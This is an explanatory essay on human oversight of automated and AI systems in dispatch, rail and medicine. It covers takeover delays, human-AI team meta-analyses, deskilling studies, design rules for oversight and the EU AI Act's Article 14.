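Supervisors of an automated plant also know less about its current state than operators who run one by hand. Manual operators may arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process is doing, but a supervisor who takes over in an emergency doesn't have that time. Watching the screen doesn't make up for this, because even highly motivated people can't pay close attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. An alarm can monitor the process instead, but then someone has to notice if the alarm breaks.

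Bainbridge based the argument on earlier research about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, and did not test it with a new experiment. But the argument applies at least as well to a busy dispatch room, where the situation may change completely in 15 minutes.

### A takeover, minute by minute

Suppose a program assigns ambulances across a city while one supervisor watches. The eastern half has 36 ambulances and gets one call every two minutes. Then a network fault stops the eastern ambulances from reporting their positions.

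| Minute | What happens | What the supervisor knows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The positions stop updating, and the program keeps using the last ones | Nothing, because the screen looks normal |
| 4 | A crew asks by radio why it is driving past a free ambulance | One assignment looks wrong |
| 6 | Another crew asks the same thing, and the supervisor stops the program from assigning eastern ambulances | The positions are wrong, but the right ones are unknown |
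| 6–18 | The supervisor calls all 36 crews, at about 20 seconds each | More every minute, although the earliest answers are going out of date |
| 18 | The supervisor assigns the first ambulance by hand | Where most crews are, and that six patients are waiting |

A real supervisor would send someone to a cardiac arrest immediately, even on a guess. But the other patients would still be waiting, and someone would have to check the three or so assignments the program made from old positions.

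If each assignment by hand takes three minutes, one person can never catch up. Let λ be the number of calls per minute, T the minutes spent finding the crews, and μ the number of assignments each of n people can make per minute. The time needed to clear the backlog is:

λT/(nμ − λ)

Two people would need 36 minutes to clear the backlog, and three would need 12. If the supervisor had kept track of the crews and needed only two minutes to check their positions, two people would clear it in six minutes. In this example, keeping track of the crews helps more than adding a third person.

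The fault was also hard to see. Bainbridge warns that automatic control can hide a problem by compensating for it until the problem is out of control, and argues that automatic systems should fail obviously. If the map had greyed out every ambulance that stopped reporting, the supervisor could have noticed the fault in the first minute.

### Does adding a person help?

It is natural to expect a person and an AI together to do better than either one alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, tested this by combining the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, which gave 370 comparisons. They measured each difference with Hedges' g, which is roughly:

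(combination's average score − alternative's average score) / standard deviation

Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, plausible range −0.39 to −0.07). If scores follow a bell curve, the average combination would rank at about the 41st percentile of the better performer's scores.

When people were better at the task than AI, however, the combination beat both (0.46). When AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (−0.54). Combinations also did better at creating things such as text or images (0.19) than at choosing between options (−0.27), although the gain on creative tasks could be due to chance.

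One team of researchers used the same experimental design on two tasks and found that people and AI together did worse than AI alone on one, and better than either alone on the other. People were right 55% of the time when spotting fake hotel reviews, AI 73%, and the two together 69%. People scored 81% when identifying birds in photographs, AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

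That matters because in more than 95% of the systems they studied, the person made the final decision. Let a be the share of decisions the AI gets right, c the share of its mistakes that the person corrects, and f the share of its correct decisions that the person spoils. The person improves on the AI only when:

(1 − a)c > af

For example, suppose a person wrongly overrules 2% of the AI's correct decisions. If the AI is right 95% of the time, this person has to correct more than 38% of its mistakes to improve the results. If the AI is right 99% of the time, even correcting every mistake isn't enough.

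The pattern has held with newer AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and combine experiments on generative AI, covering 420 papers by 26 October 2026. People working with AI did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (−0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included AI working alone, so there is much less evidence for the second figure. The agents may also have misread some papers, and the researchers checked only small samples. People working with AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, though other features of those experiments could explain this.

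In most of the experiments in the 2024 analysis, the person and the AI each made a complete decision about the same problem, so the person often had little to add. By contrast, a dispatcher who has just heard that a bridge is closed knows something the AI doesn't. The two analyses are therefore strong evidence against having someone recheck everything an AI does, but weaker evidence against having supervisors who have their own information or their own part of the work.

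### When the AI misleads its supervisor

Averages can hide how badly people do when the AI is wrong. Dane Morey, Michael Rayo and David Woods studied this in the nursing experiment mentioned earlier. Participants rated their concern about each intensive-care patient from 1 to 10. They did this without AI, with an AI estimate of how likely an emergency was, with AI notes on the patient's vital signs, or with both.

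Their scores measured how well they told emergencies from other cases, and the most misleading predictions lowered those scores by 96–120%. Suppose a nurse normally rates emergencies 8 and other patients 4, and the score is proportional to that 4-point gap. A 100% drop would then mean the nurse rates both groups the same, and a 120% drop would mean the nurse rates the healthier patients as slightly more worrying.

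AI Frontiers reports that nurses found some cases easy without the AI, but got them wrong when they saw its misleading predictions. The AI struggled with these cases too. Adding the notes to the predictions made no significant difference. The nurses couldn't reliably tell when the AI was wrong, though they didn't seem lazy and weren't deliberately leaving the decision to it.

Nearly all the participants were students judging past cases, so an experienced nurse at the bedside might notice more. But Morey and colleagues cite other studies in which neither experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicted who would recover from its mistakes. A hospital could ask nurses to record their own rating before they see the AI's, which would at least preserve their independent judgement.

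### Do supervisors lose their skills?

Bainbridge raised the concern that the first people to supervise automated plants relied on skills they had learned by running plants by hand, and that later generations might never learn those skills. There is now some evidence about both losing old skills and failing to learn new ones.

The best-known study of experienced staff comes from four Polish clinics that introduced AI to point out growths during colonoscopies. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports how often 19 doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, when they worked without the AI. The rate fell from 28.4% in the three months before the AI was introduced to 22.4% in the three months after.

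But the doctors may not have lost any skill. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and that other measures of detection did not fall significantly. The doctors may also have been busier. Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds* quotes a researcher who noted that colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382.

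A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no loss. It followed 13 doctors through about 5,000 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of colonoscopies before the period and 27.2% after it. The trial was too small to rule out a moderate loss, since its margin of error allows for a fall to about 23%. Mori worked on both studies, so the disagreement isn't between rival research groups.

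Learners seem more vulnerable. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students in which unrestricted access to an AI tutor raised practice grades by 48% but lowered results by 17% on a later exam taken without it. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a trial of 52 software engineers in which those who used AI for a coding task averaged 50% on a quiz about the task, compared with 67% for those who didn't. The AI users did particularly badly at diagnosing errors, which is much of a supervisor's job.

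How people use AI may affect how well they work without it. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people fraction problems, some with help from the AI model GPT-5, then removed the AI for the final problems. In their largest experiment, people who had used AI solved 71% of the final problems, compared with 77% for the others. Those who had mostly asked it for answers solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%. But participants chose how to use the AI, so the hints may not explain the difference. The session lasted only about 15 minutes, and some people may have been annoyed at losing the AI, so the experiment doesn't show a lasting loss of skill.

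The case closest to a control room involves accountants who had used non-AI automated software for more than a decade. When they lost access to it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks, according to Scientific American. Supervisors may lose confidence as well as skill. In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026), a physicist who worked with an AI planning tool said, "I always check the AI, and sometimes doubt myself even when I disagree." Someone in that position may still notice a mistake but not overrule it.

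### Six rules for oversight

Balfe's research on British signallers led to a set of principles for automation. *Development of design principles for automated systems in transport control* (2011) describes interviews with ten users of automatic route setting (ARS), with particular emphasis on whether they could understand and predict it. Golightly and Dadashi list ten principles. The table matches six rules for oversight with the principles that support them.

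| Rule | Balfe's principles | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Show what the system is about to do | Observable, understandable, proactive control | Moderate, mostly from interviews and observation |
| Let operators steer it without switching it off | Directable | Moderate, with some support from London's ambulances |
| Keep channels that others can overhear | None | Moderate that they help, but nobody has measured how much |
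| Preserve practice | Skill degradation | Good for learners, mixed for experienced staff |
| Test under disruption | Robust | Fairly strong |
| Staff for the surge | None | Fairly strong |

**Oversight works better when the system shows what it is about to do.** A signaller's screen could list the next five trains in the order the program plans to send them, and highlight any change. This gives the signaller time to object, which an explanation after the event does not. Bainbridge goes further and argues that if people have to check a computer's decisions in detail, it must make them in a way and at a speed that people can follow, even if another method is more efficient. That requirement can rule out methods that work well. The London Underground software that evened out the gaps between trains worked on the Victoria line even though people could hardly follow it.

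**Operators should be able to adjust the program without switching it off.** A signaller may know that one platform is closed while the program is right about everything else. With ARS, signallers worked around this by placing safety reminders on the track. A better design would let them enter "platform 4 closed until 17:30" and leave the program to handle the other trains. Golightly and Dadashi found that controllers need to keep adjusting such settings throughout a disruption because new information keeps arriving.

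**Shared channels let colleagues notice mistakes.** Balfe's principles mostly concern one operator and one machine, so they leave out what colleagues learn from one another. If an AI dispatcher sends each crew a private message, nobody else can notice that it has chosen the wrong street. It could also announce its decisions on a shared channel, as a human dispatcher does. Announcing every routine decision would make the important ones easy to miss, so it might announce only changes of plan.

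**Staff need regular practice working without automation.** Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand briefly each shift, or practise on a simulator if that isn't possible. Omer Ahmad, a doctor at University College London, likewise recommends regular sessions without AI, according to The Decoder's *Doctors detected fewer lesions after routinely using AI during colonoscopies*. But practice in quiet periods doesn't prepare anyone for a storm, and a simulator can't reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of. Bainbridge therefore recommends teaching general strategies rather than responses to particular faults. Golightly and Dadashi note that people tend not to use emergency-only tools in an emergency, so staff also need to use their backup tools on ordinary days.

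When people practice work that the machine does better, patients or passengers get worse service. Practice is also easiest to cut where the machine rarely fails. Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" argues that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators so seldom have to step in.

**Oversight should be tested under disruption.** In the signalling experiment by Balfe and colleagues, workload rose most steeply under ARS when a platform closed, and a test in normal running would have missed this. Morey and colleagues recommend testing people and AI together on cases where the AI does well, cases where it struggles and cases where it fails, and reporting the results for each separately. They have an interest in promoting such tests because they are developing software for them, but the nursing results support their advice. The ambulance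 service in the example could freeze the ambulance positions on a simulator and time how long supervisors take to notice.

A service should have enough supervisors to take over from the automation, not just enough to watch it on a normal day. Waymo's remote staff could keep up with requests from its cars until a power cut affected hundreds of traffic signals at once. A service that can't afford to keep extra supervisors on duty could train employees who do other jobs to help, but they would also need regular practice.

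Organizations often think about such rules too late. Gomez-Beldarrain, Alfrink and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Innovation Practices in Automation-Adopting Organizations*, interviewed nine people who run automation projects at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, which plans to make its ground operations autonomous by 2050. The interviewees tended to aim for full automation and to test the technology before considering workers' roles. By then, adding a way to steer the system may be expensive.

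### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. The Act's list, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, includes AI that classifies emergency calls or dispatches emergency services. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page also lists AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Supervisors must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Oversight measures must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting.

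These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for systems on the list. An amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices, they start in August 2028.

Article 14 covers some of the six rules well, especially the ability to override, but it doesn't mention practice without the system or extra staff for a surge. It requires a "stop" button or something similar that halts the system in a safe state, but there may be no safe state where coordination is dense. Patients keep calling when a dispatch program stops, and robotaxis that stopped at San Francisco's dark junctions blocked ambulances and fire engines. These systems can stop safely only if people are ready to take over the work.

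The article also requires that supervisors be able to "remain aware" that people tend to rely too much on AI. Awareness may not help much, because the nurses could have known about this tendency without knowing which predictions were wrong.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), technology policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 such policies. He argued that people often can't provide the oversight required of them, and that the requirement can make a faulty algorithm seem acceptable because someone is nominally checking it. A practitioner quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* similarly complains that too many people treat oversight as "a panacea". Green would require agencies to present evidence that an algorithm suits the job and that the proposed oversight works, and to get public approval before using it.

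Supervisors may also get the blame for failures they had little chance of preventing. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Here the operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. In the ambulance example, an investigator might ask why the supervisor took six minutes to stop the program, even though the screen looked normal. London's managers suspected their crews of sabotage in 1992, but the inquiry found only circumstantial evidence.

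These are good arguments against relying on one person at a screen for oversight, but they are less convincing as arguments for removing people. London's ambulance service recovered after staff regained the ability to correct the computer, and in the bird experiment, people with AI did better than either alone. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that variation in how people work, which designers often treat as a liability, is an essential asset. A crew that ignores the usual procedure may be making a mistake, or may be responding to local conditions such as a closed bridge.

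People's mistakes also tend to be scattered, while a fault in a program can affect every ambulance at once. A supervisor who rarely improves individual decisions may still be worth keeping to stop such a fault from spreading. This argument for supervision is consistent with Green's demand for evidence, since a service could measure how quickly its supervisors catch a widespread fault and keep them for that job.

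### Who should have the final word?

Less human intervention is safer when people have no time to intervene. Bainbridge argues that failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and that if engineers can't provide one, they shouldn't build a process whose failure would be unacceptable. For the same reason, pilots must follow their collision warnings when a controller's orders conflict with them. The Überlingen collision shows that every crew has to follow the same rule.

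Leaving the machine's decisions alone is also safer when people would otherwise change them without having any information it lacks. For example, some of the packers who chose bigger boxes did so only because they found the software's plan hard to carry out. Checking can do harm even when it changes no decisions. In one study that Bainbridge cites, a computer aid worsened performance because operators still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer added to their work.

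With more time, the choice depends on how often each side is right and which mistakes do more harm. Suppose an uncorrected AI mistake does K times as much harm as a correct decision that the person spoils. Using the same symbols as before, the person should have the final word when:

(1 − a)cK > af

Suppose a dispatcher corrects half of an AI's mistakes but wrongly changes 3% of its correct decisions. If the AI is right 97% of the time on a normal day, it should have the final word unless its mistakes do about twice as much harm as the dispatcher's. If it is right only 80% of the time in a storm, the dispatcher should have the final word even if both kinds of mistake are equally harmful. A service would have to measure these rates separately for normal days and storms, and keep measuring them, because dispatchers who rarely decide anything may get worse at spotting the AI's mistakes.

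Who has the final say can also depend on which way the decision goes. On a railway, either the signaller or the interlocking can keep a signal at red, but turning it green requires both. An emergency service could apply the same rule to AI that helps sort calls. Either the dispatcher or the program could send an ambulance, but sending a caller to a nurse line instead would require both.

This guards against the more dangerous mistake but leads to extra ambulance journeys, and the Copenhagen trial suggests there could be many. When nearly every ambulance is out, the service might let dispatchers reject an alert after asking the caller one more question about the patient's breathing.
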